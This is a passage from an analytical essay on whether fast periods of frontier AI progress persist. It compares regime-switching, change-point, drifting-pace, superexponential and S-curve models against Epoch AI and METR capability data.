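Todd also suggests that Anthropic was simply catching up. If the leading company's best model scores 160 and a rival's best score rises from 154 to 162 in a quarter, the rival's pace looks exceptional, but the frontier rises by only 2 points. Once the gap has closed, the rival can no longer make extra progress by catching up.

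The scores for Mythos fit this pattern. Its progress looked fast compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but outside analysts estimated that it was close to the industry's trend on the public index. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the analysts had converted Anthropic's own figures to get that estimate. Catching up can't explain all of the November jump, however, because Claude Fable 5.2 was above the industry's trend as well as Anthropic's own.

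The jump could also have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, the computing power used to build the model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 21 months. If Anthropic's training compute grows at a similar rate, the company couldn't repeat such an increase every few months.

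Todd describes this as bringing future capabilities into the present. Taken literally, that implies slower progress afterwards, because the company has already used growth that later models would have had. The frontier would stay near its new level until the old trend line caught up, even though the score was accurate. If the company could instead keep expanding from the higher base, progress would resume at the old pace and the gain would remain. Independent switching fits only this second case, because under it a fast period never causes a slower one.

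Todd lists two possible causes that would last. AI models might be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or they might be speeding up Anthropic's own research. Making six months of progress in two would require research to go three times as fast. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the figure at 1.6 times. Todd calculates that Greenblatt's figure would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs computing power. Even with the staff's figure, Anthropic expected progress to be less than twice as fast. Todd therefore considers a fluke, catching up or a large training run more plausible, but does not rule out the two lasting causes.

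The boost from expanding reinforcement learning could also be temporary. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. Companies at first used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could multiply that amount many times at little extra cost. Once the two use about the same amount, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total computing budget, and progress slows to its older pace from a higher level. On this argument, reinforcement learning moves the long-run trend in time horizons forward only once, by less than a year.

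That figure now looks too low. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a drop in the doubling time from seven months to four in 2024. A year at the faster pace brings three doublings, which would have taken 21 months at the older pace, so each fast year puts progress another nine months ahead of the old trend. The total gain stays below a year only if the fast period ends within 16 months. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models already covers 21 months without a return to the earlier pace. Reinforcement learning may still reach its limits, but its effect has already exceeded the original figure.

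*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) predicts an even sharper slowdown. Its model adds a reasoning component to a base component, and the total levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. On this view, there is little growth between breakthroughs, so forecasting progress means forecasting breakthroughs. The levelling-off is an assumption of the model, and the new records of autumn 2026 are evidence against the paper's prediction of a near-term plateau.

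### Whether fast periods cluster

If regimes were independent, a fast quarter would be no more common after a fast quarter than after a normal one. Persistent regimes would produce runs of fast quarters. Nobody can observe the regimes, but runs also create autocorrelation, which is a correlation between one quarter's gain and the next. With independent regimes and no measurement noise, it is zero. With persistent regimes it is

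autocorrelation = *k* × *V* / (*V* + σ²), where *V* = π(1 − π)(μ_fast − μ_normal)².

*V* is the variance in gains from switching between regimes. In the running example, *V* is 0.20 × 0.80 × 3.5² = 1.96, and the noise variance σ² is 6.25. The autocorrelation is therefore only 0.18, even though fast regimes last five quarters on average.

A correlation of 0.18 is too small to detect in a short series. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of gains. Epoch's 13 records provide 12 gains, which gives a standard error of 0.29 even ignoring their uneven spacing. An estimate of 0.18 would need about 120 quarters, or 30 years of data, to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

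Measurement noise can make the autocorrelation of gains negative, because a score that is too high makes the next gain too small. If all the noise in the example were measurement error, the autocorrelation would be about −0.20, even though the regimes are persistent. A forecaster who saw small gains follow large ones could wrongly conclude that fast periods never last.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 16 afterwards. Suppose we could label each of the 13 quarters from the start of 2023 to March 2026, and found five normal ones followed by eight fast ones. If the quarters were independent, all 1,287 possible orders of those labels would be equally likely, and only two keep each kind of quarter together, a chance of about 1 in 640. The real evidence is weaker, because the labels are hidden and researchers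 chose the break after seeing the data, but it still suggests that quarters of the same kind cluster.

Knüpling (1997), in *Testing between Different Types of Switching Regression Models*, explains that standard tests can compare a model with independent states to one with persistent states. This is simpler than testing whether there are two regimes at all, because both models have two regimes and differ only in their transition probabilities.

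Engel and Hamilton ran two such tests on the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark, French franc and British pound, using quarterly data from 1973 to 1988. Their estimated staying probabilities ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. One test overwhelmingly rejected independence for all three currencies. The other gave much weaker results and rejected it fairly decisively only for the franc and the pound. Engel and Hamilton called this difference "disconcerting", and it arose even with almost 60 quarters of data for each currency.

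Goldfeld and Quandt found something similar when they re-estimated an existing model of the US housing market with independent states, with Markov states and with a method that ties the regime to observed variables. They judged the conclusions reasonable each time, so a good fit is weak evidence for a model's assumption about persistence.

### When one cause affects many models

The main objection to treating quarters as independent is that the cause of a jump may affect many successive models. After o1, companies kept using and improving reasoning in later models, so the quarters that followed were not independent draws from the earlier distribution.

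In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the same cause reached two companies at different times. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. This supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up, but each company's progress was roughly linear after its speed-up, as a lasting change of pace would produce. Anthropic's later models also kept up the faster pace, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the increase since October 2025 at 1.9-fold.

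A method that stays in use may raise the pace of progress only briefly. Suppose a company finds a way to clean its training data that adds 5 points to any model. Every later model gets the same 5 points, so only the first one shows an unusually large gain. The pace stays high only if the company can keep improving the method or keep putting more computing power into it. In 2024, reinforcement learning had room for that kind of growth, which a single fivefold increase in model size may not have.

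Assuming independence is also more reasonable over long periods than short ones. In the persistent example, a fast regime is 75 percentage points more likely one quarter later if the current regime is fast than if it is normal. The difference falls to 32 points after one year and 10 after two. A forecaster could therefore treat breakthroughs several years apart as independent and still expect the next few releases after a jump to be better than usual.

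## The view that a faster pace, once begun, lasts

Many drivers of AI progress change slowly. Companies plan data centres years ahead, research teams grow through steady hiring, and a training method that works stays in use until a better one replaces it. If these set the pace, a faster pace should last as long as its causes do. A forecaster who holds this view treats a jump as a possible first sign of a new rate of progress and expects progress to stay fast over the next few releases.

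Progress after September 2024 favours this view over a one-time step. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, and the trend line Epoch AI later fitted to such models starts at 137. If that gain had lasted but the older pace of 6 points a year had returned, the record in June 2026 would have been about 148, rather than the actual 162.5.

### Persistent chains and change points

Goldfeld and Quandt (1973), in *A Markov model for switching regressions*, replaced Quandt's independent draws with a Markov chain. As their survey from the same year shows, their first estimation method calculated each period's regime probabilities from the starting probabilities and the number of periods since, wrongly leaving out the scores in between. If the starting probabilities equal the regimes' long-run shares, the resulting likelihood is the same as for independent states, so the method can't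 detect persistence. Hamilton credits Stephen Cosslett and Lung-Fei Lee with the first correct calculation, in 1985.

A regime with staying probability *p* lasts exactly *d* quarters with probability *p*^(*d*−1) × (1 − *p*), because it must continue *d* − 1 times and then end. The expected duration of 1 / (1 − *p*) is the average over all values of *d*. When *p* is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects:

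| Staying probability per quarter | Expected duration | Chance of lasting more than two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 quarters | under 1% |
| 0.80 | 5 quarters | 17% |
| 0.90 | 10 quarters | 43% |
| 0.95 | 20 quarters | 66% |
| 0.98 | 50 quarters | 85% |

AI data can rule out only the lowest of these values. The faster pace began in September 2024 and was still in place eight quarters later, when GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on Epoch's line. Any staying probability of 0.75 or more gives at least a 10% chance of a run that long. The expected duration could therefore be as short as four quarters, and the data put no upper limit on it.

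A change-point model goes further and rules out any return. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, wrote it as a Markov chain in which the state can only stay where it is or move on to the next regime. With two regimes and the numbers of the earlier example, the transition matrix becomes

| Regime this quarter | Normal next quarter | Fast next quarter |
|---|---|---|
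| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that the chance of the fast regime is again 20% and a gain of 8 points raises it to 54%. The models agree up to this point, then make different predictions:

| Quarters ahead | Fast, independent states | Fast, persistent states | Fast, change-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 31% | 62% |
| 8 | 20% | 23% | 69% |

The probability rises in the last column because a normal regime can still turn fast, but a fast one can't end.

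The two persistent models also differ in how they account for a disappointing quarter. After gains of 8 and then 3.5 points, the persistent chain gives a 15% chance that a fast regime began and then ended. The change-point model rules out that history, so under it either the large gain or the small one must have been luck. It gives a 32% chance that the fast regime is still in force, compared with 24% for the persistent chain.

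In a change-point model with two regimes, the fast pace never ends. Adding a third allows for a later slowdown, possibly to near the original pace, but it also means that the fast pace must eventually end. The researcher has to set the number of regimes in advance. Chib provides a way to compare such models, though a series with only one visible change contains little information about a second.

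Hamilton usually allows a return to an earlier regime because a government that has changed its policy can change it back. AI companies are less likely to forget how to train reasoning models, which is an argument for a one-way change. But keeping a method preserves only the level of capability, so the pace of progress could still slow.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most careful test of whether progress sped up comes from Epoch AI, which in April 2026 compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The simplest was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models that didn't have to meet, so it allowed for both a jump in level and a change of pace. For a third, an algorithm determined whether to add a bend and where. The other five curved upwards continuously, some barely noticeably, with the most extreme being a hyperbola that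 reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch tested predictions instead, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the capabilities index, the procedure was:

1. Fit each curve to the scores up to June 2024.
2. Predict the later scores and record the errors.
3. Add the next observation to the data, refit every curve and predict again, until the data run out.

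Epoch chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion before making the comparison. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Separate lines predicted best on the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the comparison is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up all at once.

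These three measures are not independent evidence of a speedup. Capability scores and time horizons move closely together, so a speedup in one should appear in the other. All three also lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks, and companies have targeted them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

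The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

### A step of 5 points and a pace of 14

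A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, separates the initial step from the change of pace. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line then rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, so by June 2026 they would be about 18 points apart. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of this gap, and the faster pace accounts for the rest.

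Epoch classified every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. It did not infer these two regimes from the scores, and a forecaster in September 2024 would not have known that this division would matter. Epoch also notes that the reasoning label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing power used for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning.

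Dating the change from the scores alone may give a different answer. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record for non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months it rose by 11 points, most of the way to the pace of reasoning models. The 6-point average combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. A hidden-state model fitted only to the scores might well place the change in spring 2024, before any reasoning model was available. That would match the break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so neither date is secure.

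The slope of a trend line also depends on where it starts, and a line that begins just after a jump will be flatter than one that includes the jump. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models begins with GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. GPT-4 scored 126, while a version of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo released three months later scored 113. There was no progress on the index for almost a year after GPT-4, which shows that a jump doesn't always start a fast period.

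### Does a pace become safer with age?

In a Markov chain, a regime's age has no effect on its chance of ending. By contrast, the Lindy argument holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Scott Alexander applies this argument to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander agrees that exponential growth always levels off eventually, but says this doesn't help predict when. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow, but it continued at the same rate. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted that METR's time horizons would level off, but the next model's time horizon was far above their curve.

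For a process that nobody understands, Alexander's default is that it will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that a trend of age *T* continues for at least another *s* years is then

*T* / (*T* + *s*).

For two more years this is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

A Markov chain can produce the same formula. Suppose a regime has a constant rate of ending, but the forecaster doesn't know that rate and starts by treating all values as equally likely. Each year the regime survives makes high rates less plausible, so the forecaster expects it to last longer, even though the actual rate hasn't changed. After *T* years, the forecaster's probability that the regime will last another *s* years is exactly *T* / (*T* + *s*).

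The result depends heavily on which trend the forecaster has in mind:

| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 13% |
| The faster pace since September 2024 | 2 years | 33% |
| A possible further speedup since November 2026 | 1 month | 92% |

Alexander's 22% applies to rapid progress in general. The same reasoning gives little reason to expect that a new speedup will last, so it can't justify raising the trend line after Claude Fable 5.2.

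Using the argument after a surprise raises a further problem, because it assumes that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random point in its life. If a new score far above the trend line prompted the forecaster to ask whether the old pace is over, the moment is not random, and the score itself is evidence that the trend may have changed.

If a regime's chance of ending depends on its age, a model can include that directly. Durland and McCurdy (1994), in *Duration-Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth*, let the transition probabilities depend on the number of periods since the regime began. Lam used a similar model and found that output growth slows over an expansion. A fast regime could therefore last for years while its pace gradually slowed.

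### Letting causes change the odds

Alexander thinks that understanding what drives a trend is better than relying on its age. Regime-switching models can use such knowledge by letting the transition probabilities vary. Francis Diebold, Joon-Haeng Lee and Gretchen Weinbach published a model of this kind in 1994, as did Andrew Filardo. Psaradakis and Sola (2017), in *Markov-Switching Models with State-Dependent Time-Varying Transition Probabilities*, give the usual formula:

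staying probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* × *z*))),

where *z* is an outside indicator, *a* sets the probability when the indicator is zero, and *b* sets how strongly the indicator matters. If *b* is zero, the staying probability is constant. The formula keeps the result between 0 and 1 for any value of *z*.

Filardo applied the idea to US industrial production, with an index of leading economic indicators as *z*. Estima, a statistics software company, found clear errors in the published results and re-estimated the model on 514 months of reconstructed data. With fixed probabilities, an expansion has a 2.8% chance of ending in any month. When the probabilities can vary, the chance is 1.2% if the index was flat in the previous month, 6.5% if it fell by 1%, and 28% if it fell by 2%. If the index were irrelevant, letting the probabilities vary would improve the fit this much in only about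 one in 2,000 samples.

For AI, a natural indicator is the growth of computing power. Suppose the fast regime has a 0.95 probability of continuing from one quarter to the next while computing power grows at its present rate, and 0.70 once that growth slows. If growth stays at its present rate for two years, the fast regime has a 66% chance of lasting throughout. If growth slows after one year, the chance is 20%. A forecaster with good information about data centre construction could therefore predict the end of a fast period before it appeared in any scores.

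These numbers are invented, and the real values can't be estimated from AI data. Hamilton notes that even in economic data, regime changes are often too rare to measure how they depend on an indicator. AI has had one clear change of pace, so the value of *b* has to come from a theory of what drives progress.

Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, shows that the standard filter is valid if the indicator is uncorrelated with the current hidden state, given the observed data. Using last period's value usually satisfies this condition, but not if the data respond to the regime with a delay. AI scores do, because companies see the results of their research months before they release a model. A company that notices faster progress internally may order more chips before the public index reflects it. Growth in computing power would then be partly a result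 of the fast regime, as well as a cause.

An indicator can also stop working. Psaradakis and Sola describe how growth in M2, a measure of the US money supply, helped predict changes between booms and recessions until the official definition of M2 changed. In a longer sample that included the new definition, M2 had no significant effect, and the model's regimes no longer matched the accepted dates of recessions. Computing power could become unreliable as an indicator in a similar way, since companies now use much more of it for reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

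### If computing power slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a theory of how the pace depends on computing power. Their model has two equations:

- *Y* = F(*A* × *C*)
- d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the computing power used for training, and *A* measures how efficiently algorithms use that computing power. *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

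Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires *A* to grow λ/β times as fast as *E*. Algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, and F is a power law, so does the time horizon:

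growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power.

If the growth of computing power halves, so does the pace of progress. The length of a fast regime then depends on how long companies can keep expanding their computing power.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms throughout. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each group. Their main estimate is that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, which would make a slowdown in the growth of computing power hold back progress more.

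Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicts that AI will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are probably too late because the model starts from the old seven-month doubling time, but the proportional link between computing power and pace could still hold.

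The speedup of 2024 is harder to explain with the model. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's computing power for research and development grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025, so according to the model the pace should not have changed. It probably did because companies put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which the model does not treat separately. Evidently, a change in how companies use computing power can start a fast regime even when the total keeps growing at the same rate.

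### If AI does the research

The model of computing power rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. It does so by assuming that experiments, and not researchers, limit progress. That assumption has become harder to defend since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI such a doubling would require:

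1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
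3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Several months into the speedup, the necessary increase is perhaps 10 times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times, up from about 4 times in the spring. Such reports may be too high, but Cotra's argument requires such a rise. Human teams grow only at their old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

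One version of the Whitfill model replaces *E* with a combination of experiments and labour, in which labour has a weight of 0.67, and sets λ/β at 0.95. In this version, a tenfold increase in labour, with no growth afterwards, would eventually multiply *A* by 10^(0.95 × 0.67), or about 4.3. The researchers estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, so this gain is worth about 14 months of algorithmic progress. A single increase in AI's help, however large, would therefore produce a one-time gain, after which progress would return to its old pace.

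AI's help could keep growing, however, because better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, research labour rises in proportion to *A*, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. With the same weights, algorithms would eventually improve at a steady rate about 35% faster than with human teams growing 1.6-fold a year. Overall progress, which also depends on training compute, would be only about 14% faster. The increase would last, but it is far smaller than the doubling at Anthropic.

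Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds instead that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers working on it has grown. If so, each improvement adds more than enough AI labour to find the next one, and progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed supply of chips.

Much of the disagreement is about how much experiments limit research. In the model with labour, the feedback sustains itself without more chips only if λ/β multiplied by labour's weight is above 1. Whitfill and colleagues' figures give 0.64. Forethought measures research effort by researchers alone, which is equivalent to giving labour a weight of 1, and its estimate is above the threshold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' figures, most of a doubling in pace would fade unless computing power also grew faster, whereas under Forethought's estimate, the pace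 would keep rising beyond the doubling.

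## The view that progress bends smoothly and has no separate regimes

If Forethought's estimate is right, each improvement in AI software would make the next one come a little sooner, and no single estimate of the fast pace would stay accurate for long. Other causes of progress also change gradually, as companies add chips every month and research teams grow. Many small improvements then reach the public together in the next AI model. On this view, the pace is always changing, and a two-regime model approximates a curve with straight lines. It gives a date for the switch between regimes even if nothing unusual happened on that date.

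### A pace that drifts

The usual statistical form of this idea is the local linear trend model. It has no regimes. Measurement noise and luck affect the scores as before, but the pace changes by a small random amount in every period:

pace = previous pace + drift.

This equation replaces the transition matrix. If the drift is always zero, the pace never changes and the trend is a straight line.

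Level and pace are both hidden. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates them by alternating between prediction and correction, as the Hamilton filter does. It adds the estimated pace to the estimated level to predict the next score. The gap between the actual score and the prediction is the surprise, *e*, and the correction is

- new level = predicted level + *K*₁ × *e*
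- new pace = old pace + *K*₂ × *e*.

The weights *K*₁ and *K*₂ depend on the relative sizes of the noise, the luck and the drift. Suppose their standard deviations are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.25 points a quarter. The prediction error then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as the noise in the regime example, and after enough quarters the weights settle at 0.6 and 0.1.

Now a model scores 6 points more than predicted, when the estimated pace was 3.5 points a quarter. The filter raises its estimate of the level by 3.6 points and its estimate of the pace by 0.6 points a quarter, from 14 to 16.4 points a year. Its new forecast is above the old one by 4.2 points after one quarter, 6 points after a year and 8.4 points after two years. The filter treats part of the surprise as noise, part as a permanent gain and part as a sign of faster progress, rather than resetting to a new pace or returning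 to the old one.

A regime model produces different forecasts from the same data. The table shows each model's forecast of the pace in the following quarter, in points per year. As before, the regime model starts from a 20% chance of the fast regime.

| Gain this quarter | Drifting pace | Two persistent regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| 6.5 points | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| 9.5 points | 16.4 | 22.4 |
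| 15.5 points | 18.8 | 25.1 |

In the drifting model, the estimated pace always changes in proportion to the size of the surprise. The regime model's estimate changes a lot when a gain helps distinguish its two regimes, but hardly at all once the probability of the fast regime is close to 1. After a gain of 9.5 points, the regime model's forecast falls from 22.4 points a year back towards its long-run average of 16.8, while the drifting model's forecast stays at 16.4 for every future quarter. The drifting model's uncertainty grows with time, and a year ahead its 90% interval for the pace runs from about 11 to 22 points a year.

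The size of the drift matters as much here as the staying probability does in a regime model. If the drift were four times as large, the 6-point surprise would raise the estimated pace to about 22 points a year. The 12 gains between Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models are too few to estimate the drift well, so a forecaster has to choose its size largely by judgement.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

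A drifting pace is equally likely to rise or fall. Superexponential growth is a stronger claim, that each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The early part of such a curve looks ordinary. Its first five doublings take 16.4 months, compared with 20 at a steady pace.

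Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason to expect an infinite time horizon on some software engineering (SWE) tasks. A model that notices and repairs all its mistakes can keep working for as long as a task requires. Suppose that a model fails only through mistakes it doesn't repair, and that its time horizon is inversely proportional to their number. Raising the share of mistakes it repairs from 80% to 85% then lengthens the horizon by a third. Going from 85% to 90% lengthens it by half, going from 90% to 95% doubles it, and reaching 100% removes the limit.

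This works best where checking is easy, because a model can write its own tests and keep improving its code until it passes them. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that public models could complete half of such tasks at lengths between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed few new ideas. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. AI's growing role in AI research could also bend the curve upwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled.

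*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that doubling times fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Redwood Research later put the figure for 2025 as a whole at about three and a half months. Greenblatt also noted that 2025 had brought no very large jumps, despite big increases in reinforcement learning and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. This is roughly what we would see if progress were speeding up gradually.

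The best-known superexponential forecast has nevertheless predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve in which models could complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of that year. When GPT-5 was released in August, its horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes. The forum user tdko called this strong evidence against the curve, because catching up would have required the horizon to double about every six weeks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares later forecasts with the length of tasks that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. The *AI 2027* horizons are 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' own figures, while horizons calculated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The superexponential curve is therefore about three times too high even when compared with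 benchmark results.

Naam's comparison also suggests that the shape of progress depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Some other capabilities were still growing exponentially. A superexponential curve may therefore fit progress on code that is easy to test, but not on research as a whole.

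The unit of measurement can also make the trend curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. If a model's ability rose steadily, its horizon would double quickly a few times in that range and then appear to slow down. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is thus a much larger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

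### Two S-curves multiplied together

The opposite smooth forecast is that progress will level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the Wharton paper of February 2026, applies this idea to the 15 models that had led METR's measurements up to November 2025. Its model multiplies two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × base(*d*) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(*d*)),

where *d* is the release date and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. For models without reasoning, the second term in the brackets is zero. Both components follow the logistic curve:

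- base(*d*) = σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)
- reasoning(*d*) = σ(θ₁*d* + θ₂)

Each component grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its maximum at an inflection point, and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

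The paper also proves that in a simpler version, which multiplies *k* evenly spaced S-curves, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale starts proportional to *k* and falls by one unit each time a curve levels off. Growth in this version can only slow down, while the full model can also speed up because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning model. A model built from smooth curves therefore needed a dated break to fit the recent data.

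In a second analysis, the paper fits a single S-curve and estimates its inflection at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the single curve because it was fitted to minimise this error, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives less weight to a large miss on the newest model. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and says its purpose is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

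The single curve failed quickly. It placed the inflection in June 2025, when the horizon would be at half its maximum. The leading models of June and July 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of one and a half to two hours, which implies a maximum of only three to four hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded that maximum, with even the bottom of its interval at 5.3 hours.

The two-part model allows more growth, but the scores of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with it. Both components had passed the halfway point by 6 June 2026, so neither could double again, and the horizon could never reach four times its June level. The record on the capabilities index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, though some of that rise may come from Epoch's refitting, which added 3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. At 5 points per doubling, the horizon grew three- to fivefold in five months, depending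 on how much of the rise came from refitting. Under the model, growth should already have been slowing by then.

That conversion extends the link between the two scales beyond the range where METR has measured it well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used until mid-2026. But the index alone shows no plateau.

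Progress could still level off later. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in such data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the aircraft speed record kept rising as better technologies replaced propellers and then turbojets, each of which had reached its limits, but it stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nothing replaced the last technology. The new scores contradict the paper's date for a plateau but give little information about when a later one might come.

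### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested how well the shape of the curve can be determined from the measurements. It used item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take different exam questions. The formula has the same form as the capabilities index, but it gives a model's chance of solving a single task, based on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the task's human completion time, plus a component specific to each task. That component is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

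The analysis then let ability follow four curves over time, with extra variation for individual models. The data ran through GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
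| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

If ability rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially, here doubling every 4.3 months. Under the quadratic and the fitted power law, it grows superexponentially.

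The analysis compared the four curves by expected log predictive density, which estimates the log probability a curve would give each result if it were fitted to all the others. Summed over the dataset, the curves' scores differed by at most about 6 points. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, were all 0.067. Adding METR's older models reduced the largest difference in predictive density to about 3 points.

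Because the differences are small, the choice of curve depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The data hardly changed the prior estimate of that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

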